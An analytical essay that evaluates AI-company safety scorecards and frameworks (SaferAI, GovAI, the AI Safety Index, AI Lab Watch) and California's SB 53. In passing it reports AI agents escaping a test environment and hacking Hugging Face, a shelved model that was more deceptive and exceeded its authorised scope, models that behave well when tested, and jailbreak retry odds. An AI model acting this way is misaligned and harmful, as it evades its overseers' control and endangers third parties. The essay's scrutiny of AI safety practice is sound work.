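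If the chance of proof drops to 1%, the expected losses drop to $10,000 and $1,000. Both companies would then include the clause, so it would no longer distinguish between them. The legal argument therefore depends at least as much on enforcement as on the size of the penalty. For the smallest company covered, the penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

The statute lists ten topics on which a company must describe its approach, from thresholds to internal governance, but sets no minimum strictness for most of them. A company can therefore describe a lax approach and follow it. Developers below the size limits face no penalty, and these may include some of the smaller companies whose clauses earn SaferAI's top marks.

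Which document counts as the framework also matters. SaferAI grades Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic may rely on its separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. If it does, breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not count as failing to comply with its framework, though the law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply.

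### Enforcement so far

As of mid-November 2026, there seem to be no reports of a penalty under SB 53. The closest case is a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) likewise describes claims of nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

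The lawsuit still supports part of the defenders' argument. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. If the state wins, an untrue assurance could cost a company far more than $1 million, and the same legal theory might also apply to companies too small for SB 53 to cover. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

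The case also shows how hard it can be to get proof. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in September that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI for information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that two months later the state complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even so, if a state investigating a well-known attack has trouble getting records, it would probably struggle to learn that an internal committee had skipped a meeting.

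*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the enacted law only makes companies describe how they approach using third parties. The law does protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General. Those employees may be the state's best chance of learning about broken promises inside a company.

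### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

Liability may also encourage companies to promise less. A company that writes "we will commission an annual audit" can be liable for missing one, and it can avoid that liability by writing "we may commission an audit" instead. SB 53 permits either wording, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "may". Even the fairly reliable company in the example above would save an expected $5,000 by choosing it. If nobody valued the score, both companies would write "may", and the law would have made their frameworks less informative.

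Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this exposure "reflects the accountability that Frameworks are intended to provide". That is a good answer to a company that complains about the exposure, but the company could still rewrite its text to reduce it.

The grades themselves are a better answer. Since vague wording loses points, a scorecard gives companies a reason to keep firm promises in their frameworks even though the law makes those promises risky. The earlier charge was that companies that care about their scores will write for the graders. Here, caring about the score helps, as long as the law penalizes false promises heavily enough. Whether companies value points more than they fear lawsuits is an open question. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in August 2025, but this is weak evidence about the law's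 effect because SB 53 did not become law until the end of September.

California could also limit vagueness directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the first choices the state faces. If the state insisted on detail, companies would have less room to fall back on general language, however SaferAI rated their frameworks.

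### Does a better framework mean less risk?

The weakest premise in the defence is that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Stelling and colleagues state this assumption openly and suggest further work on how closely strong commitments correlate with documented practice.

This premise is hard to test. Only twelve companies have been graded, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test would also need a measure of risk. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and counts of smaller incidents can mislead because companies with more capable models have more opportunities for serious ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, even though OpenAI has the second-highest overall score and the highest for identifying risks. A company with much weaker models might avoid such an incident even with a very thin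 framework. Comparing only the five leading developers would be fairer, but the correlation would then have to exceed about 0.88.

The OpenAI case therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it shows that a developer can get a relatively high score and still fail seriously. The disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch over Meta is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of practice.

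Defenders could make the more modest claim that a high score shows how much a company has promised in terms outsiders can check. This would be useful to a regulator even if the score did not predict safety. But Stelling and colleagues find so much discretionary language in current frameworks, and so many safeguards that companies promise to specify later, that they think the documents may work better for a company's own planning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

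## The case for grading what companies do and decide

The third view is that a scorecard should credit companies for the tests they run, the safeguards they maintain and the good decisions they make. A grader who applied this view strictly would give no credit for a promise of annual audits until an audit had taken place, but would give full credit to a company that tested its models thoroughly and barely mentioned testing in its framework. No published scorecard is that strict, and the three designs that come closest all grade both what companies do and what they write.

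### Implementation, decisions and outcomes

Someone grading a company's conduct can look at implementation, meaning whether the company carries out the processes its framework describes. Much of this is a matter of record, such as whether the company tested a model before releasing it. The grader can also look at decision quality, meaning how well the company reasoned from the evidence it had at the time. A company can implement its framework perfectly and still decide badly. It might run every promised test, get worrying results, and release the model anyway because a rival is about to launch.

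Outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company releases a model after tests and safeguards have cut the chance of a serious incident to 2%, while a careless company releases a similar model with a 20% chance. There is a 78% chance (0.98 × 0.80) that neither company has an incident, in which case a grader who went by outcomes would see no difference between them. There is also a 1.6% chance (0.02 × 0.80) that only the careful company has an incident. The grader would then rank the careless company higher, even though it took ten times the risk.

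A grader can learn more from outcomes as they accumulate. After ten such releases, the careful company would have an 82% chance of a clean record and the careless one only 11%. But if each release carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at the careful company and a 1% chance at the careless one, both would probably still have clean records after ten (99% and 90%). So for the worst risks, a grader has to judge a company's decision on the evidence available at the time, and the company holds most of that evidence.

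### GovAI's rubric

Alaga and colleagues at GovAI designed their rubric to grade frameworks, but nine of its 21 indicators concern the company that has to carry out the framework.

| Category | Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptable | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
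| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to comply | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff have the means to do the work | Access to resources, autonomy |
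| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

To assess credibility, graders look for reasoning that connects a company's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, and for evidence supporting each step. A framework with every expected element can still fail on credibility if its tests don't detect what they are meant to. Following common practice isn't enough to earn a good grade either. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

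The adherence criteria come closest to grading conduct. To grade autonomy, for example, graders consider whether a company protects its safety staff from interference by the product team. For competence, they can give credit for a record of similar work. But they are still forecasting whether the company will comply, not establishing that it has.

Two of the criteria also give companies credit for how they word their frameworks. Alaga and colleagues define external scrutiny by whether the framework "includes explicit commitments" to periodic review, although one of the indicators is whether third parties actually audit implementation. The feasibility criterion favors modest promises, because a company that commits to little can easily meet its commitments, so graders have to account for this under credibility.

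Each criterion gets a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), including E. Graders consider how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A means further improvement would be marginal.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to assign the grades. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion and give their reasons, and the organisers average the grades. A Delphi study starts the same way, but the experts then see the group's grades and an anonymous summary of its reasons, discuss them at a workshop, and may change their own grades. This encourages them to reconsider, but it takes longer, and they may defer to the most prominent expert. In an audit, the graders see confidential information, and they may interview staff, read financial records and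 watch safety tests. Alaga and colleagues think audits would help most with grading credibility and the three adherence criteria, if the company cooperates.

The paper that proposes the rubric lists six limits. The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a D learns what to improve but not how. Its concepts are hard to measure objectively, and few people have the expertise to apply them. The criteria are probably incomplete, the middle grades are hard to tell apart, and the rubric doesn't weight some criteria more than others. The lack of sample commitments does have an advantage, because a company that wants a better grade has no model answer to copy.

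The lack of weights is more serious. A framework could get Fs for both credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria. If an A is worth 5 points and an F 0, its average would be 3.6, between a B and a C, even though following it faithfully would not keep risks acceptable. Alaga and colleagues use this case to argue against a single overall grade.

They suggest that graders who want a total score anyway multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplication solves the problem in the example, since a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights wouldn't change how companies compare, because they combine into one constant that multiplies every company's total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power.

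### The AI Safety Index

Unlike GovAI, the Future of Life Institute has graded actual companies, in four editions of its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They arranged this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave companies a letter grade for each domain within their expertise, and chose how to weight the indicators in it. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

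| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
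| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The institute's commentary gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C. The C fits the scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI missed a C+ by roughly 0.02, about what it would have gained if one of the seven experts had graded it a full letter higher in one of the six domains (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), so such small differences between letters don't deserve much attention.

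A company's framework makes up only a sixth of its overall grade. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, and the experts found things there that someone reading only the frameworks would miss. No company had run a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm) on its flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of the model.

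Whistleblowing is an even better example of what the broader evidence adds. The experts thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A grader who saw only the policy would have had no reason to lower the grade.

Letting each panel member set their own weights also makes it harder for companies to tailor their documents to the index. SaferAI publishes its weights, so a company can work out how much a new clause might add to its score. It can't do this for the index, because the panel members' weights differ and their individual grades are confidential. But readers can't reconstruct a grade either, so a company that disagrees with its C has no particular judgement to dispute.

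The current harms domain mainly covers outcomes, such as scores on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company's decisions to release its models were sound. An expert could consider such a decision when grading a domain, but the panel does not have to.

Much of the evidence about conduct is also self-reported by companies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It left out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

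### Credit for signing

Five of the ten indicators for information sharing give companies credit for gestures of cooperation: reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, signing the EU's Code of Practice, joining the Seoul commitments, endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and answering the institute's own survey. If the experts weighted all ten indicators equally, these five would make up a twelfth of the overall grade.

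Some of these gestures matter more than others. Signing the EU's code creates duties, and answering the survey gives the panel evidence it would otherwise lack. But a company whose answers describe good practice already benefits from them, and the survey indicator rewards it again for replying. Endorsing the superintelligence statement is a policy position and doesn't show how well a company manages its own risks.

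The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the frameworks domain. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published framework, yet they gained some marks for signing safety commitments. One of the experts dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F, but this is the sort of credit that critics of scorecards object to, and it appears in an index mostly meant to assess more than what companies put in writing.

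### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch went further towards grading what companies do. He began it alone and without funding, and rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. He listed actions that could improve safety and collected public information on whether companies were taking them. He grouped the criteria into categories, and weighted both criteria and categories by how important he thought they were at the time.

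Stein-Perlman (2025) set high standards. In the planning category, he wanted companies to prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety proves difficult. He gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek zero. One of the security standards was that companies prepare to protect their models and code, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even from a top-priority operation by the most capable attackers. The best score on that standard was 5%, and five of the seven companies got zero.

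A zero for planning means that Stein-Perlman found no public evidence of a plan worth crediting. OpenAI may have had no such plan, or may have kept one private. His evidence was also only as good as the companies' reports. In June 2025, he argued in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, that companies' reports on their tests mostly fail to support their claims.

Some readers shared Stein-Perlman's doubts about his percentages. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100% or 37% would mean. That is a fair question. A reader can learn from a score of 26% for planning that Stein-Perlman judged Google DeepMind to have done better than Anthropic, but the score does not correspond to any particular state of preparation.

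Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 but said he might return to it or hand it to someone else. A scorecard of what companies do takes a lot of upkeep because companies release models and run new tests far more often than they rewrite their frameworks. The AI Safety Index used his list of companies' safety research and added later publications.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

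OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows what each design would capture. The company called off the planned release on 28 September 2026 after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and had been more deceptive. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

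From outside, this looks like a good decision, since OpenAI gave up a release because of bad test results. To judge how good, a grader would need to know how the results compared with those of models that OpenAI did release, whether it considered a limited release, who made the decision, and how much money was at stake. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it still had a new model to sell. A grader can't grade the outcome, because nobody will find out what the shelved release would have done. Even if the model would have proved harmless, holding it back may have been right given the tests.

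SaferAI's graders would not record the decision, because it did not change the text of OpenAI's framework. Under GovAI's rubric, experts answering a survey could treat it as evidence that OpenAI complies with its framework and lets its safety staff prevail over its product team. But they would be guessing about both, because the framework may not have required the decision and the safety staff may have had little to do with it. An auditor could settle much of this by reading the test results and interviewing the people involved.

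The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence almost four months before the decision, so only a later edition could include it. Because the decision fits none of the indicators exactly, the experts might count it under risk assessment or existential safety, or pass over it. They would have OpenAI's account of the tests and whatever the company chose to add in the survey. AI Lab Watch was the most natural place to record a single action like this, but it had been inactive for a year.

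All of these graders would also face a selection problem. Outsiders learn of a shelved release when the company announces it or somebody leaks it, but they are less likely to learn of a model that did almost as badly and was still released. If scorecards began to reward shelved releases, companies would have a reason to publicise them, and to claim they dropped a model for safety when the reason was commercial. Goodhart's law applies to conduct as well as to clauses, although conduct is usually harder to fake.

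Calling off a public release also doesn't address every risk from a model. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it. A grader would want to know what OpenAI continued to do with GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

### Culture

Less than a week after OpenAI shelved the model, David Robinson said publicly that the company was not careful enough. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major launches and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

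Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him attributing the approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

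His most concrete evidence is about who works at OpenAI. In a passage quoted on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Robinson says that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He asks companies to bring in such expertise, and to wait for new science on making models behave well when unobserved before building much more capable ones. He thinks rules and laws are not enough without a change of culture, but he expects the stronger incentives for safety to come from outside the companies.

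OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, a spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The shelved release supports that reply but doesn't refute Robinson, since a company that finds a serious problem just before launch and stops in time may still be too careless earlier.

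Colleagues disagreed about parts of his argument. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and thought that practices adequate a year earlier were no longer enough. Miles Brundage also sided with Robinson and regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He wrote that some lessons require experience, but that companies also ship products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that Brundage had nothing to regret, because iterative deployment had been a massive success. roon argued that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage replied that people mean many different things by the term, and that he regretted its "giving license to sloppiness".

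Robinson is one departing employee, and he had hired a public relations firm, although he says he alone decided to speak out. His testimony still carries weight because he led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's framework. He thinks the company fails to take enough care, yet SaferAI ranks its framework second of twelve. Anyone who reads that rank as a measure of how OpenAI manages risk has to account for his view.

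His argument also raises a problem for grading conduct. Culture affects which problems staff notice and whether they speak up, often before there is a test result or a decision to grade. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Graders could count staff who have worked in aviation or nuclear safety, but a company could then hire a few and ignore their advice.

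Even dramatic events can be hard to interpret. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety team. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim. One of the institute's indicators is whether employees feel able to report safety concerns. The dismissals would count heavily against OpenAI if they were retaliation, but hardly at all if they were ordinary discipline, and a panel expert would have to grade the company without knowing which they were.

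## Do high scores go to weak provisions?

If graders reward clauses for being present, some provisions that do little about a risk should have earned good marks. SaferAI published its reasoning, so we can look for them. A provision is weak if a company could follow it fully without reducing the danger much. By that standard, xAI's condition for loss of control is one of the weakest.

### xAI's honesty threshold

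xAI's August 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Its only numerical condition for loss of control is that a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark must be below 50% before xAI deploys the model.

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks again in a setting that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the tester has the model play a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, the tester counts the answer to the tourist as a lie.

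Models can also dodge the question, which doesn't count as dishonesty. A model that lied in 49% of cases and dodged the rest would meet xAI's condition without giving one honest answer. Still, the condition would have excluded Grok 2, an older xAI model that lied in 63% of cases. Grok 2 was honest in 14%, and the other 23% were mostly evasions.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch called xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless". He thinks a 50% dishonesty rate is far too high, but his main objection is that even a low rate would be poor evidence about loss of control. He worries most about a model that has its own aims and behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model has every reason to be honest in a test. A model that lies about mammoths is doing what its instructions seem to call for, which is a different fault from pursuing its own goals. He adds that the rate would become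 even less informative if xAI optimized for a low one.

xAI reasons that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely, so a developer should measure and reduce it. That is sensible as far as it goes. But the company also concedes that a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test, and it calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It doesn't explain why a dishonesty rate of 49% would make any of them acceptably unlikely.

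The framework's other threshold concerns misuse. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Stein-Perlman thought this was on the right track, but xAI doesn't specify whether the rate covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Users can also keep rephrasing a request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who finds a working jailbreak can keep using it. A model with a low average answer rate on a fixed list of questions may therefore still be weakly protected against misuse.

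### What the threshold earned

SaferAI's graders cite the MASK threshold under five criteria, all of them in risk analysis and evaluation.

| What the criterion covers | xAI's mark | The graders' main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds, at least in words | 25% | The threshold is clear, but xAI doesn't show that MASK indicates the risk |
| Danger thresholds in numbers | 10% | The same explanation, word for word |
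| Thresholds for safeguards against a misaligned model | 25% | The threshold is vague, and xAI may be measuring before or after safeguards |
| Evidence that the thresholds keep risk tolerable | 10% | xAI uses one number for both the danger and the safeguards |
| A policy of halting when safeguards fall short | 50% | A condition for deployment could amount to a policy of holding models back |

Four of the five marks are low, and the graders share part of Stein-Perlman's objection, since they also question what MASK has to do with loss of control. But in their explanations, none of them objects to the threshold of 1 in 2. If xAI had written 1 in 100, the same reasons would have applied and the marks would presumably have been the same. SaferAI's method therefore gave xAI little reason to choose a stricter threshold.

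xAI's 50% for halting should have been lower under SaferAI's own rule about discretionary language. The graders note that xAI sets no condition for stopping development and describes no process for withdrawing a model. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system that makes a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. It also allows deployment when the expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. Anthropic got the same 50% for a commitment to pause training.

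This mark matters because the criterion is heavily weighted. Under SaferAI's published weights, it contributes 6.5 of xAI's 21 points for risk analysis and evaluation (0.65 × 0.20 × 50), and the five criteria together contribute about 12. The MASK threshold accounts for at most those 12 points, since the graders cite other passages under the same criteria. The five criteria contribute about 3 of xAI's 16 points overall.

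Anthropic also has 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. It scores higher than xAI on thresholds and related policies (29% to 25%) but lower on risk tolerance (7% to 13%), where xAI gets credit for naming a number of deaths and a monetary amount of damage. Google DeepMind has 21% as well, although the paper's appendix lists 18%. A reader looking only at this dimension would conclude that the three companies analyse risk about equally well.

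In risk treatment, xAI's mark drops to 5%, the lowest of the twelve companies. Its passage on security shows why most clearly. xAI claims that its standards are enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its most important model information. The graders gave this claim 25% as a security goal under risk analysis, but 0% under risk treatment, where they looked for the measures that would achieve the goal. Stein-Perlman found the claim implausible and suggested that xAI let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly.

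xAI also got 0% for how thoroughly it draws out a model's abilities during testing. The graders considered this gap especially serious because xAI relies so heavily on benchmarks. Overall, xAI ties with NVIDIA for eighth place. SaferAI's total therefore doesn't present a weak framework as a strong one, but a regulator who used the score for risk analysis alone could easily be misled.

### G42 and the other companies outside the leading five

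G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third overall, with 24% for the framework that SaferAI helped write. Its best scores include 90% for a management-level risk committee, where the median company gets 0%, and 90% for its security goals.

G42's security goals show the same gap as xAI's, although G42's text is much better. G42 scores 90% for setting out what each level of security should achieve, up to making it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could obtain the model's weights. It scores only 34% for the measures that would achieve this, and 10% for evidence that they would be sufficient. The goals are specific enough to be useful to an engineer or an auditor, but 90% is a high score for goals that the company has not shown it can reach.

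Given SaferAI's involvement, readers may suspect that its staff helped G42 write to the checklist and that its graders were lenient afterwards. Some of the marks are evidence against both suspicions. G42 scored only 7% for risk tolerance, which is central to SaferAI's approach, and 2% for safeguards against a misaligned model, which its framework doesn't mention. Anyone drafting mainly for the score would have filled those gaps first. But SaferAI may have recommended such provisions and G42 may have declined them, and graders can favour a client in close calls without intending to. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor AI Lab Watch grades G42, so there is no outside mark for comparison. An independent team could settle much of the doubt by rescoring G42's framework.

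Stelling and colleagues count 24 of the 65 top criterion scores at companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). This may mean that the leaders have something to learn from the others, or that those companies face less pressure to keep their promises.

The five leading developers have more than their share of the top scores. If the 65 top scores had been spread evenly across all twelve companies, the other seven would have had about 38 (65 × 7 ÷ 12) rather than 24.

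Individual marks are more informative than the count. Amazon has the highest mark for security measures, 74%, for nearly three pages on its encryption standards and its use of mathematical methods to verify critical components. Amazon runs a large cloud business and presumably does most of this already, which fits the explanation that other developers could learn from it. Microsoft's 50% for internal audit probably has a similar origin, because it rests on company-wide procedures.

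Cohere's best mark, 75% for prioritising the most severe and probable risks, fits neither explanation. No other company scored as high on this criterion. To satisfy it, a company should give each of its risk models (step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about) a severity and a probability, publish these scores and deal with the worst first. Cohere wrote that it identifies risks from its models' capabilities, then assesses the likelihood and severity of potential harms. It also rates various harms from low to very high.

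But Stelling and colleagues observe that Cohere's ratings don't apply to risk models, and that no company publishes such ratings for its risk models. They gave Cohere 0% for its risk-modelling method. By their own checklist, 75% looks far too high. This may be the clearest case of a weak provision with a high mark, even though Cohere has the lowest total. Cohere's text isn't especially ambitious, so the mark is most likely the result of generous scoring.

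### What an audit clause is worth

G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75% for external audit, in both cases for reviews of compliance. Either company could pass such a review with safeguards that don't work, as long as it had followed its own procedures. The graders acknowledged this limit in Anthropic's case but still gave the company the second-highest mark discussed in their results.

The graders were much stricter about internal audit. G42 also promises independent internal audits of compliance, but they gave it 10% for these, reasoning that checking compliance is different from assessing whether risks and controls are managed effectively. The paper reports the same score as 25% in two other places and as 50% in its appendix, so some of these figures may be left over from earlier drafts, but all of them are well below 90%.

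Part of the difference may come from G42's further promise to seek outside expert advice when it assesses capabilities and safeguards, which the graders cite in support of the 90%. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that G42 will seek this advice only "as deemed appropriate", which should have reduced the promise's value under their usual rule.

SaferAI's treatment of compliance audits affects which company ranks first. External audit makes up 2.5% of the overall score. If the graders had given Anthropic and G42 10% for it, as they gave G42 for internal audit, Anthropic would have lost about 1.6 points and fallen from first place to just behind OpenAI. G42 would have lost 2 points and stayed third.

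OpenAI got its 50% for outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, which come closer than Anthropic's clause to testing whether the protection works. A grader who cared most about effectiveness could reasonably have scored OpenAI's clause higher.

Compliance audits can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but how useful they are depends on those rules. An auditor who checked xAI against its loss-of-control threshold would have to pass a model that lied in 49% of its MASK tests.

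### Whether other graders agree

Undeserved scores can also be looked for by comparing SaferAI's scores with those of graders who use more judgement or more evidence. For example, SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the other graders reverse that order.

| Grader | Meta | Google DeepMind | What the grade covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 21% | 20% | Frameworks only, in their 2025 versions |
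| Future of Life Institute, frameworks | C- | C | Frameworks, with evidence up to June 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | D+ | C | Six domains, including frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 20% | Safety practices in general, as of 2025 |

SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to mean much. The institute's panel, guided by SaferAI's indicators, also graded the two companies only a third of a letter grade apart on frameworks. Its overall grades are further apart, and AI Lab Watch's are further apart still.

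So Google DeepMind's lead grows when graders consider more than the framework. This supports the view of Stelling and colleagues that their scorecard and AI Lab Watch measure different things. If empty clauses in Meta's framework had fooled SaferAI, the panel should have scored Meta well below Google DeepMind on frameworks too. But the comparison is imperfect. Both companies issued new frameworks in April 2026, so the panel graded different documents than SaferAI did. The panel also used the same indicators as SaferAI, so it may have missed some of the same problems.

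SaferAI and the panel both graded the frameworks of five companies, and their rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind (a rank correlation of 0.9). This would be good evidence that SaferAI's totals reflect real differences in the quality of frameworks if the graders had been independent. Because they were not, the agreement mainly shows that experts who were free to depart from SaferAI's percentages ranked the companies in nearly the same order.

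The panel was harsher on xAI, at least in words, and gave its framework a D. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, got a D-, partly because they had signed safety commitments. Taken literally, these grades mean that xAI's whole document, including its thresholds, safeguards and whistleblower protections, was worth only a third of a letter grade more than no document. SaferAI can't make this mistake because it grades only published frameworks. Experts may be better at spotting a bad threshold, but they can still give credit for gestures.

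### The easiest criteria to satisfy emptily

The easiest criterion to meet is probably "tone from the top". Under SaferAI's checklist, graders look for language that makes clear the company's strong commitment to managing risk, so they score the wording itself. Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI all got 50%. Amazon earned its score partly by stating that it aims not to expose capabilities that could create severe risks.

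The neighbouring criterion, risk culture, is nearly as easy to score well on. One of xAI's scores there is 50%, given partly for a survey of its employees' views on future developments in AI, which xAI lists among the kinds of information it "may publish". xAI also got 75% for protecting employees who raise concerns. Its average for culture is 58%, second only to Anthropic's 63%, while Google DeepMind's is 12%. Few people would infer from this that xAI has a much stronger safety culture than Google DeepMind.

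But statements about culture add little to a company's total. Multiplying each mark by its criterion's weight shows which doubtful provision adds the most.

| Provision | Mark | Points added to the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's statement that it takes safety seriously | 50% | 0.4 |
| Cohere's sentences on prioritising risks | 75% | 0.5 |
| G42's security goals | 90% | 0.8 |
| xAI's conditions for holding back or shutting down a model | 50% | 1.6 |
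| G42's compliance audits | 90% | 2.3 |

Together, these provisions would add about 5.5 points to the score of a company that had scored zero on the five criteria. That is roughly the gap between NVIDIA's 16% and Meta's 21%, but much less than the gap between NVIDIA and Anthropic. Some of the provisions also require more than others. G42 would have to pay for its audits and give the auditors access, while xAI's statement about safety requires nothing of it.

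Criteria that call for evidence are much harder to satisfy with words alone. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards against misuse would meet their thresholds. To score higher, a company would have to report experimental results, such as how often a safeguard resisted jailbreaks, and a drafter can't honestly supply those unless someone has run the experiments.

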